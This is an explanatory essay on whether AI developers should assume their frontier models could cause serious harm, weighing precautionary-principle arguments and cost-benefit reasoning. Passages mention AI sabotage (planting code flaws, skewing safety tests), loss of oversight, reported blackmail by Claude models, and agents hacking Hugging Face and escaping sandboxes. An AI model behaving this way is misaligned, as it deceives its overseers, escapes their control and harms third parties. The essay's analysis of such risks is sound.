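# Safety-first norms in advanced AI development: should developers assume their systems could cause serious harm?

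## What it means to assume that an AI system could cause serious harm

Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence assume that a new system could cause serious harm until they have evidence that it cannot. This assumption is a working rule for when the facts are missing. Writers on the regulation of harmful substances call this kind of rule a precautionary default.

The systems in question are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Because that level keeps rising, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do rather than by a fixed amount of computing power. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. These safeguards include filters against misuse, monitoring, limits on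 access and security around the weights. Developers use capability evaluations to find out what a model can do, and in this context they mainly test for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks.

An example of this assumption in practice is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). A developer that uses such a bar can hold a model back without proof that it would hurt anyone.

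### A rule for action, not a forecast

Gun-safety instructors teach a similar rule. New Zealand's Firearms Safety Authority puts "Treat every firearm as loaded" first in its safety code. It says the aim is to create a mindset, and it also tells people to check every firearm themselves. Nobody who follows the rule believes that every gun is loaded. Gun Talk's *The 4 Rules of Firearms Safety*, an article for shooters, calls the rule "not a statement of physical fact" and warns against exceptions because accidents happen with guns that somebody was sure were empty.

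The comparison is limited because a shooter can open the chamber and look, while nobody can yet inspect a frontier model so quickly or conclusively. The gun rule is also meant as a permanent habit, whereas a precautionary default is provisional. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes such defaults as assumptions that regulators use when they lack adequate information and should replace once they have it. For example, toxicologists often take the exposure they found acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 to get an acceptable dose for people, so that 50 milligrams becomes 0.5. The factor is a margin for what they don't know, not a claim that humans are a hundred times as sensitive as rats.

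Bodlović, who works on the theory of argument, uses an example to show when it is reasonable to act on something one doesn't believe. Anne is about to leave home on a cloudy day with a 50% chance of rain, and she has to decide at once whether to take an umbrella. She might carry it for nothing, but if she leaves it and it rains, she will get soaked and may fall ill. Her evidence favours neither answer, but leaving the umbrella would be the worse mistake, so she presumes that it will rain. If her companion Jim shares her values, he should then go along with the presumption or bring evidence against it.

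Criminal courts presume that a defendant is innocent, whereas developers who follow this norm presume that their system could be dangerous. Courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and they would do so even if most defendants were guilty. A default of this kind therefore doesn't imply any estimate of how likely harm is, but it does depend on a judgment about which error is worse, which people can dispute.

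OpenAI took this stance in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), described by the company as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company wrote that some people in the field thought the risks fictitious and that it would be delighted if they turned out to be right, but that it would "operate as if these risks are existential", meaning as if humanity's survival or long-term future were at stake. A developer can take this stance while thinking disaster unlikely, because guarding against a harm that nobody has ruled out requires neither predicting catastrophe nor dismissing the risk. In the later *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI used milder wording, saying it treats the risks of superintelligent systems "as potentially catastrophic", which is compatible with almost any estimate of the odds.

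### Three defaults for a new model

Suppose a developer tests whether a newly trained model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the results are ambiguous. The developer's next step depends on whether they started by assuming that the model could cause serious harm.

If the model counts as safe until someone shows it to be harmful, the developer releases it. Regulators often treated industrial substances this way, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites asbestos as a case that turned people against the practice. Authorities ignored the possible harm because they had no scientific proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and such proof often arrived too late to prevent severe damage. A company that may sell its product until somebody proves harm also gains little by investigating the risks itself.

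A developer could instead have no default and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis each time. For each option, the developer multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the option with the highest total. Bodlović considers the objection that Anne needs no presumption, only the chance of rain and the strength of her preferences. The objection has some force for umbrellas because Anne has a forecast, but a developer may have no comparable estimate. Suppose releasing a model would bring 1 unit of benefit but could cause a catastrophe that does 10,000 units of harm. Release breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. A developer who cannot tell whether the true probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 would hold the model back based on the first figure and release it based on the second.

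While a developer weighs whether a model could cause serious harm, the model is either available or it isn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about chemicals, which regulators have to treat one way or another while they wait for evidence. So a developer who claims to have no default assumption may well have an unstated one.

Under the precautionary default, the developer withholds or restricts the model until evidence supports lifting those limits. This moves the burden of proof from those who say the system is dangerous to those who say it is safe. The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay guarding against serious harm. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, calls the shift in the burden of proof the most controversial part of the principle.

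According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proponents of an activity have to show that it is safe up to a certain threshold. Some critics take this as a demand for absolute proof of safety, which the encyclopedia calls a misconception. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper that doubts the long-term value of general intelligence on evolutionary grounds, similarly argues that proponents of AGI should have to demonstrate that the risks are manageable, and that this does not amount to a prohibition. That seems right in principle, but a threshold that no developer could meet would effectively be a ban, so the level of the threshold matters a great deal.

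### The harms at issue

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market. In the safety-first norms of AI developers, "serious harm" mostly refers to the gravest cases of malicious use and malfunction.

In misuse, a person wants to do damage and the model helps, for example by finding a way into a hospital's network or by supplying know-how for a biological or chemical weapon. The concern is uplift, meaning how much more that person could do with the model than without it. In loss of control, the system acts outside human oversight and people can no longer reliably correct or stop it, which can happen without anyone intending harm. OpenAI names both dangers in a statement that Cyber Daily quotes, warning of "cyber or biological harm" and of systems that "operate beyond meaningful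 human oversight". The 2025 edition of the Chinese government's AI safety framework is starker, raising the prospect of AI systems "competing with humanity for control", according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026).

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. One specific worry about misalignment is sabotage, in which a model uses the access people have given it to damage their work. It could, for example, plant a flaw in the code it writes for them or skew the results of a safety test, while the developer still appears to be in full control.

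Evidence about one of these harms may have little bearing on another. A low score on a hacking test gives some reassurance about cyberattacks but almost none about whether the model would tamper with an experiment. Similarly, a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents does nothing to stop sabotage.

### The four parts of the norm

"Assume it could cause serious harm" needs more detail before anyone could follow or break it as a rule. Philosophers of precaution have tried to supply that detail. In one general form, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Randall, if the evidence for a threat is stronger than some level E and the threat is graver than some level T, the response must go beyond some level R. Specifying E, T and R makes it fairly definite when to act and how strongly, but leaves open when the remedy may end and who is responsible for it. A usable norm for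 AI has to specify what triggers it, what evidence lifts it, what it requires in the meantime, and whom it binds.

Developers could assume that a model might cause serious harm simply because it is new and more capable than the last one, or because of a particular test result. According to Ethics Unwrapped, most versions of the precautionary principle require both a threat of serious damage and some minimum of scientific knowledge about it. Ethics Unwrapped doubts that AI meets the second condition, given how sharply experts disagree. But if developers waited for experts to agree before making the assumption, they would lose most of the benefit of precaution.

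The safety case is the leading candidate for the evidence that lifts the default. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough to release in a particular setting. Engineers have long used them in the aerospace, nuclear and car industries. Because a safety case applies to a particular setting, an argument that a model is safe for a hundred vetted testers does not establish that it is safe for the public.

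The norm may require anything from closer monitoring to a halt in training. Randall wants a remedy to both protect people from the threat and produce more evidence about it. By that standard, locking a model away without examining it is a poor remedy, because the developer learns nothing more about the threat.

A law can bind every developer in a market to this norm, while a company's own policy binds only that company. *The Conscience Fallacy* notes that the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions, so the company judges whether it has met its own obligations.

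Real policies tend to be clearer on some of these parts than on others. The Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers sabotage. The company recommends a strong argument that systems with a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" (quoted in *The Conscience Fallacy*) will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. This specifies what triggers the default and what evidence would lift it. But Anthropic offers it as a recommended standard for the industry, which developers are not bound to follow.

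### Where the idea comes from

The precautionary principle probably began in German environmental law in the 1970s. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". This version is fairly weak because it rules out only one reason for inaction. Stronger versions, such as the Wingspread statement of 1998, also place the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

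Yudkowsky (2001) drew a similar attitude from engineering in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was asking how to design an AI that would reliably benefit people. He noted that "conservative" means opposite things to different professions. Someone making a conservative estimate of a toll bridge's revenue assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay, while an engineer making a conservative design assumes that ten times as many as expected will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He argued that AI designers should reason like the engineer and assume that the system improves itself quickly, that it could probably hide hostile thinking if it tried, that its programmers make fundamental philosophical errors, and that nobody gets a second attempt.

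He also warned that it is always possible to pick assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible, and he recommended overdesign especially where it takes little extra effort. Two of his remarks suggest that he did not treat the assumption purely as a working rule. He held that an extremely rapid rise to superintelligence was both the conservative assumption and the most likely outcome. He also thought a good programmer would keep a "professionally paranoid awareness of the risks" even if all the evidence so far had pointed against those risks, which is closer to the permanent gun rule than to a default that evidence can override.

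The idea reached more AI researchers in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in Asilomar, California. The institute drew up a list of principles from published reports, and attendees revised the list in small groups and then voted. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles in the final list, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

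Two of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) bear directly on precaution. Under "Capability Caution", researchers "should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is "no consensus". Under "Risks", people must plan for the dangers that AI systems pose and work to reduce them, above all those that threaten catastrophe or human extinction, with an effort "commensurate with their expected impact".

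Neither "Capability Caution" nor the "Risks" principle is quite a precautionary default. "Capability Caution" means not assuming a ceiling on what AI can achieve, which is a much smaller commitment than planning as though there were none. The institute's own writer went further in *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), explaining the principle as the view that it is safer to assume no upper limits until there is concrete evidence of what AI can achieve. The "Risks" principle ties effort to expected impact, meaning probability multiplied by harm, so it still depends on weighing the odds. A third principle comes closer because it requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in ways that could lead to rapid growth, whether or not anyone has shown a particular system to be dangerous.

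The researchers whom Conn interviewed about "Capability Caution" agreed with it for very different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville compared it to cryptography, where people plan for the worst case, and added that "if we are wrong we will still be in great shape". That is true only if the preparation takes little money or effort. Guruduth Banavar of IBM agreed because he did not want artificial limits on how advanced AI could become, a reason that has little to do with precaution. Dan Weld of the University of Washington accepted the wording but disliked what he took it to imply, that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He worried more about job loss, and about terrorists using AI to kill people. The principle does not forecast an immediate danger, but people who promote a rule like this often do, as Yudkowsky did, so Weld's suspicion had some basis.

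*Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) collected more technical doubts about the "Risks" principle. Patrick Lin, of California Polytechnic State University, objected to the word "commensurate". He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world but had a probability of 0.000001%, and warned that the large numbers would "break the math". With eight billion people alive, that probability gives 80 expected deaths, which an ordinary safety regulator could handle. The problem arises when one also counts all the future people who would never live, because the expected loss can then become arbitrarily large and outweigh every other consideration.

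Weld objected that the principle focused on how intelligent a system is. He thought the immediate risk depended more on how much a system can do on its own, and under what constraints. Knight Capital's trading software was far less intelligent than the Go-playing program AlphaGo, but it lost $440 million in forty-five minutes, while AlphaGo could not hurt anyone.

Nate Soares, then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found the principle too vague. He argued that attention should go where it is most useful, which sometimes means working on a smaller risk because nobody can make progress on the larger one. He proposed a replacement with "more teeth", which would have stated that machines able to learn and plan at a human level or above pose enormous accident risks if people mishandle them, and that building them "calls for extraordinary care".

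## Why assume harm: unequal errors and irreversible losses

A developer who doesn't know whether a new model is dangerous can make two mistakes. They can guard against a model that would have hurt nobody (a false positive, or type I error), or fail to guard against one that does damage (a false negative, or type II error). The case for assuming harm rests mostly on the claim that the false negative is much worse.

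People already weigh these errors differently in different settings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists doing ordinary research mainly try to avoid false positives, because an accepted false claim distorts later work, while a missed connection may only slow progress. But a regulator who wrongly believes a chemical is safe can cause a disaster, so several philosophers think regulators should prefer false positives to false negatives.

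In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel connects this preference to the older argument from inductive risk. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer may depend on how bad a mistake would be. The usual objection is that accepting a hypothesis is different from acting on it. That distinction matters less for a laboratory deciding whether its model has passed a safety test, because the laboratory will act on the answer.

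Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies the two errors to AI regulation. In his model, a regulator compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking an innovation with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. The regulator should block the innovation if the first loss is small relative to the second, and allow it if the first is relatively large. In between, the best policy is to "wait-and-monitor".

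### The break-even probability

To find how likely harm must be before a precaution is worth its cost, let *p* be the probability that a model would cause serious harm, and *L* the loss if it did so without the precaution. The precaution costs *C* whether or not the model is harmful, and prevents a share *e* of the loss.

Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the developer pays *C* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, the part that the precaution fails to prevent. The precaution is better on average when

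*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*,

which simplifies to *C* < *peL*. The break-even probability is therefore

*p*\* = *C* / (*eL*).

Suppose a precaution costs 20 and would prevent half of a 10,000 loss. Then *p*\* = 20 / (0.5 × 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4%. A developer who puts the chance of harm at 1% should take the precaution, because it costs 20 and saves 50 on average. At 0.1% it would save only 5, so they should skip it. A developer can therefore be 99% confident that a model is harmless and still be right to take the precaution.

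The result depends on *e* as much as on *L*. If the precaution prevented only 5% of the loss, the break-even probability would rise from 0.4% to 4%. A filter that stops nothing isn't worth buying however likely the loss is, yet people who argue for caution tend to focus on how bad the loss would be.

The break-even probability also depends on whose losses are counted. If a company would bear only 100 of the 10,000 and ignored the rest, its break-even probability would be 40%. Two developers could therefore agree about the facts and the odds and still disagree about whether to take the precaution. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the related objection that adding up costs and benefits in this way ignores who gets the benefits, who bears the risks, and whether the people bearing the risks agreed to do so.

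### What waiting is worth

The formula assumes that a developer decides on the precaution once, but a developer can often wait and decide later. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Claude Henry worked out the value of waiting when a choice can't be undone.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner can either preserve or clear for farming. The owner knows roughly what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, since it may contain valuable genetic information. If the owner preserves the forest now, they can still clear it later, but clearing it is irreversible.

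In the OECD's figures, an owner who waits and finds that the forest is valuable keeps it and gets 320, instead of the 140 from clearing it. If the forest turns out to be worth little, the owner clears it and gets 140, instead of the 60 from keeping it. Quasi-option value is the increase in expected benefit from being able to wait and find out, and it exists even for an owner with no particular dislike of risk.

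The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Suppose releasing it now is worth 30, and releasing it after a delay is worth 27 because waiting loses some of the benefits. There is a 10% chance that the model is harmful, in which case releasing it causes an irreversible loss of 200. Never releasing it is worth 0.

| Choice | Model is harmless (90%) | Model is harmful (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
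| Release now | 30 | 30 − 200 = −170 | 10 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 27 | 0 (never released) | 24.3 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 27 | 27 − 200 = −173 | 7 |

Releasing now is worth 10 on average, so a developer choosing only between now and never would release now. Waiting is much better if it reveals whether the model is harmful, because the developer can then shelve a harmful one. If waiting reveals nothing, the developer faces the same gamble and has lost 3. Delay therefore helps only if somebody learns something from it, as the OECD also stresses.

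Even a weak test can justify a short delay when the possible loss is this large. If a test never raises a false alarm but catches only half of harmful models, waiting for its result is worth 15.65, which is still more than releasing now. With these numbers, waiting is better as long as the test catches more than about 17% of harmful models.

Irreversibility matters just as much. If the developer could withdraw a harmful model quickly enough to limit the loss to 20, releasing now would be worth 28, and even a perfect test wouldn't justify the wait. This is one reason to be more careful about publishing a model's weights, which nobody can recall, than about offering access through the developer's own servers, which the developer can cut off. But cutting off access won't undo harm users have already done.

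The argument does not always favour caution. In climate policy, people have used it to argue for postponing emissions cuts, since the science is improving and money spent on cuts cannot be recovered. The OECD replies that warming also continues during the delay and may be irreversible. For AI, "waiting" can likewise mean a developer delaying a release or a government delaying a rule, and these have opposite effects on risk.

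*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in complex systems the losses from intervening late often multiply, whereas the losses from acting early, such as by adding guardrails after interim tests, often only add up. Where that holds, waiting for better evidence can lead to far greater losses than regulating early. It won't hold for every AI harm, so anyone applying the argument to a particular harm would have to show that its losses multiply.

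There is also little evidence about how valuable waiting usually is. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. For a frontier model, the size of *L* may likewise matter more than any adjustment for timing.

### Weak and strong precaution

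The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn this reasoning into a rule, but its weak and strong versions differ greatly in what they require. Under a weak version like the Rio declaration's, which requires only cost-effective measures, a developer could still release a model with ambiguous test results, provided they skipped further precautions because of the cost and not because harm was unproven.

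The stronger Wingspread statement applies to any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". It calls for precautionary measures without limiting them to cost-effective ones. It also shifts the burden of proof and requires an open and democratic process that considers every alternative, including not going ahead. Under such a rule, the developer with ambiguous results would have to restrict the model or make a case for its safety. The precautionary default in AI is closer to Wingspread on the burden of proof but to Rio on how grave the threat must be.

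Critics argue that neither version is useful, which Steel calls the dilemma objection. They say that the weak version is trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong version contradicts itself because precautions carry risks too.

Steel replies that the weak version limits which decision rules people may use. For example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it recommends against cost-benefit analysis where nobody has numerical probabilities. The history of asbestos also shows that not everybody already complies with it. Still, the weak version doesn't settle what a developer should do with a particular model.

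### When to plan for the worst case

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is one candidate for a more definite rule. It is far too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that pays 7 or 6 with one that pays 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first because 6 is more than 5, even though the second could pay more than twice as much.

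The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a restricted version in 2006, borrowing conditions from John Rawls. He imagined a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or getting shot, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely each outcome is, B looks like the sensible choice. Gardiner would follow maximin when four conditions hold:

- People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
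- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have outcomes they could not accept.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner (2004) had already argued that climate change meets Rawls's conditions. The probabilities of abrupt change were unknown and some possible outcomes were catastrophic, while stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2% of world production. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that with such a loss Americans' income would double by 2062 instead of 2060.

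AI fits the conditions less neatly. The worst outcomes are clearly unacceptable and reliable probabilities are scarce, but the condition about gains is harder to meet. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), argues that eliminating the worst-case scenarios associated with AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". That is a strong objection to using maximin to justify a permanent ban, but a much weaker one to a delay, where the developer in the earlier example gives up 3 units out of 30. Gardiner's rule therefore supports holding a model back for testing more readily than it supports never building it.

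The cautious option also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum. A laboratory that holds back its own model doesn't secure that minimum if a competitor releases a similar one.

Steel thinks Gardiner's cases are too easy. When a precaution requires little sacrifice and would certainly prevent a catastrophe, many decision rules recommend it, so such cases don't show which rule to follow when the precaution requires more sacrifice or might not work. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions about precaution even in core cases. It proposes that a handful of practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and argues that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

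Steel proposes making precautions proportionate to the threat, which he breaks down into two tests. The first, consistency, requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. The second, efficiency, favors the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

Suppose a laboratory adopts the rule "if an action might possibly lead to catastrophe, don't take it" and uses it to justify stopping all research. Stopping might also lead to catastrophe, for example if better AI would have helped to contain a later pandemic, so the rule forbids stopping as well and fails the consistency test. A rule that required some scientific evidence of catastrophe could pass. If a model had given useful help with a biological weapon in a test, the laboratory would have evidence against releasing it, and probably no comparable evidence that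 a three-month delay would be catastrophic. Efficiency would then favour limiting access to vetted users over withholding the model entirely, if both gave enough protection.

### Does the principle forbid everything?

Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) makes the best-known objection to the strong version of the principle, rejecting it because "it leads in no direction at all". In the cases that matter, every option creates some risk to health or the environment, including doing nothing. A principle that prohibits risky steps therefore prohibits regulating, not regulating and everything in between.

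According to Ethics Unwrapped, Sunstein suspects that supporters of the principle miss this because they are prone to loss aversion, the tendency to hate losses more than one enjoys gains. They notice the harm a new technology might do and overlook the benefits they would forgo by restricting it.

One reply, from the philosopher Per Sandin, is that a precaution always guards against something in particular. Doctors give surgical patients antibiotics to prevent infection, so he doesn't count the growth of resistant bacteria against the practice when judging whether it is precautionary. Steel rightly rejects this, because nobody setting antibiotic policy should ignore resistance. An AI laboratory that ignored the dangers of its own restrictions would make the same mistake.

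A better reply is that Sunstein criticises an unusual version of the principle. Alan Randall, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, points out that the objection assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions require a severe threat, and the risks are often far from equal. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends even the strong version, which he reads as a rule about the burden of proof. On his account, it requires firms to research the dangers of their products before harm occurs, but it doesn't require them to eliminate all risk, and it takes trade-offs into account.

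According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel also checked the historical record and found that regulators had imposed no regulation in many of the cases that critics cite as excessive precaution. Where they did regulate, the measures were mostly limited and fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Delays in responding to real threats had often led to serious and lasting harm. This is decent evidence that regulators of chemicals and consumer products have erred towards doing too little. It is weaker evidence about AI, because withholding a very capable model could have far worse consequences than putting a warning label on a sweetener.

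The break-even formula can account for Sunstein's point. Suppose the precaution has a probability *q* of causing another disaster with a loss of *M*. Its total expected loss is then *C* + *qM*, and the break-even probability becomes (*C* + *qM*) / (*eL*). If *M* is also 10,000 and *q* is 0.1%, the threshold rises from 0.4% to 0.6%. If *q* is 1%, it rises to 2.4%. A dangerous precaution needs a stronger justification, and sometimes it won't have one, but the developer can still use the formula to decide.

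### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Because *L* is in the denominator of the formula, a larger loss lowers the break-even probability, which is the problem Patrick Lin saw in the Asilomar principle on risks. If the loss were 10 trillion instead of 10,000, the break-even probability would be four in a trillion. Anyone could justify the opposite policy just as easily by imagining an equally large loss from going without AI.

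Some formal versions of the principle have this problem in an extreme form. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Peterson formulated a rule that removes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. Since almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero, the rule could leave a developer with no options. Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) proves impossibility results for two plausible formulations. The results show how hard it is to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. People accept such trade-offs all the time, so this is a serious problem for a rule that requires avoiding catastrophe no matter what must be given up.

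Sunstein adds the case of a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser but still very bad hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends heavily on eliminating even one of the catastrophes, it may have no money left for the hazards that are almost certain to happen.

The usual reply is to consider only credible threats, as Gardiner's fourth condition requires. David Resnik, whose version the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible. These might appeal to precedent, analogy with known cases or how well the hypothesis fits with other knowledge. This excludes merely imagined disasters. But Resnik allows that a plausible threat can still be extremely improbable, so his test alone doesn't stop vast losses from dominating decisions. One could also ignore threats below some minimum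 probability, but any exact cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

For AI, a better answer is that the argument doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. In the worked example, the precaution is worth taking if the chance of harm is above 0.4%, and that figure doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people. Gardiner's everyday example of precaution is insurance, which people buy against losses that will probably never happen. However, if the real chance of serious harm from some model were one in a billion, an expensive precaution would be justified only if *L* were astronomically large, and a developer would have good reason to distrust the argument.

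### When nobody knows the probabilities

The formula seems to require a number that nobody has. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

Some economists deny that this kind of uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman thought that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since we can infer one from their choices. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from his dogs' choices about cars and strangers. It doesn't follow that the dogs know the odds, or that anybody should act on the numbers. He also rejects treating every outcome as equally likely, because ignorance supports equal odds no more than any others.

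But to use the break-even formula, a developer only needs to know whether the probability of serious harm is above or below the threshold. If experts could say only that it was somewhere between 1% and 10%, the whole range would be above the 0.4% threshold and the precaution would be worth taking. Sunstein gives a similar example, in which a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulator should go ahead without knowing the exact benefit.

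This doesn't help when the range includes the threshold, say from 0.1% to 2%. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, describes the same difficulty in the debate about whether to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer. If precautions start at a certain probability and the margin of error spans it, nobody can be confident of applying the rule correctly.

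For such cases, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by guarding against it. He compares an option that could bring 10 or −5 with one that could bring 15 or −6. People should take the chance of 15 if the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial, but the first option is much more attractive if that difference is a matter of life and death. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI as well as for pandemics and climate change, when the probabilities of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn before taking precautions.

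Not knowing the probabilities can also be a reason to delay a release, because waiting may reveal better information about them, as the OECD notes. The losses from each kind of error may be harder to estimate. Kaivanto argues that no one can credibly identify them for foundation models, the broad class that includes frontier models, because these models are general-purpose. A developer can partly get around this by considering one harm at a time, such as help with a biological weapon, where it is easier to say what the loss would be and what a test would have to show.

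## Arguments against the assumption, and how they differ from dismissing the risk

People reject the precautionary default for different reasons. Some think serious harm from AI isn't plausible. Others accept that it could happen but would act only after someone proved that a system is harmful, as regulators did with asbestos. Still others take the danger seriously but prefer another policy, such as securing hospitals' networks instead of withholding a model that could break into them.

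Developers who reject the assumption for different reasons might all release a model with ambiguous test results on biological weapons. They would differ if a better test later showed that the model helps people make such weapons. A developer who finds the harm implausible would probably look for a fault in the test, while one who was waiting for proof would withdraw the model. A developer who prefers another policy for managing the risk might already be paying for checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

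### A test for dismissal

Someone is dismissing the risk, rather than arguing about it, if they don't say what evidence would change their mind and they treat missing evidence of harm as evidence of safety. They may still turn out to be right, because these criteria concern how they respond to evidence, not whether their view is true.

Finding nothing can be good evidence of safety if somebody searched well. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous before a test, and *d* the share of dangerous models that the test catches. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability that a model is dangerous after passing it is

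*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose *p*, the probability that a model is dangerous, is 10%. Passing a test that catches half of dangerous models lowers it to 5.3%, and passing one that catches 95% lowers it to about 0.6%. If nobody ran a test, the detection rate *d* is zero and the probability stays at 10%. The absence of harm so far is therefore reassuring only to the extent that a real danger would have caused harm by now.

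People who wait for proof of harm can say what would change their minds, but their weakness is how they act until they get it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast recorded in July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord says one mistake is to treat "we don't know" as "permission to carry on as usual".

### Andreessen and LeCun

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the web browser company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in 2023. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes his view that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is "a profound category error", since AI is not a living being shaped by evolution. Andreessen (2023) wrote that AI is owned and controlled by people, "like any other technology".

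Andreessen argues that software is not the kind of thing that can decide to kill people, and no test result could count against that argument. Yet in the same essay he demanded a testable hypothesis from his opponents, and asked what would falsify it and how anyone would know they were getting close to danger. Those are fair questions, but he could not answer them for his own view. His argument also covers only harm that software decides to cause, and not harm by a person who decides to build a weapon with a model's help.

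By 2026 Andreessen was talking more about the speed of change. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks utopians and doomers are both "too optimistic about the pace of change", given the messy reality of eight billion people. In a conversation that June, he said that many barriers to progress are institutional, including regulation (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026). Events can contradict these claims, which makes them an improvement on the category error argument.

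He has also pointed to Anthropic's finding that writing about dangerous AI in the training data contributed to blackmail by its Claude models. If that is right, a model can pick up harmful behaviour that nobody intended, without any evolutionary drive, and his 2023 reason for confidence looks weaker. His view also matters more now that he sits on the US president's science and technology council, as CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* notes.

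Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called a series of incidents "totally preventable", including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. He said that the agents were doing what people had asked them to do, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

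LeCun attributes what went wrong to a faulty sandbox, so his argument doesn't rely on missing evidence. His explanation may well be correct, and developers could partly check it by building better sandboxes and seeing whether the agents stay inside. But he doesn't say what kind of incident would worry him, and almost any escape can be described as a fault in the sandbox, so he can't use this explanation to decide when to start worrying.

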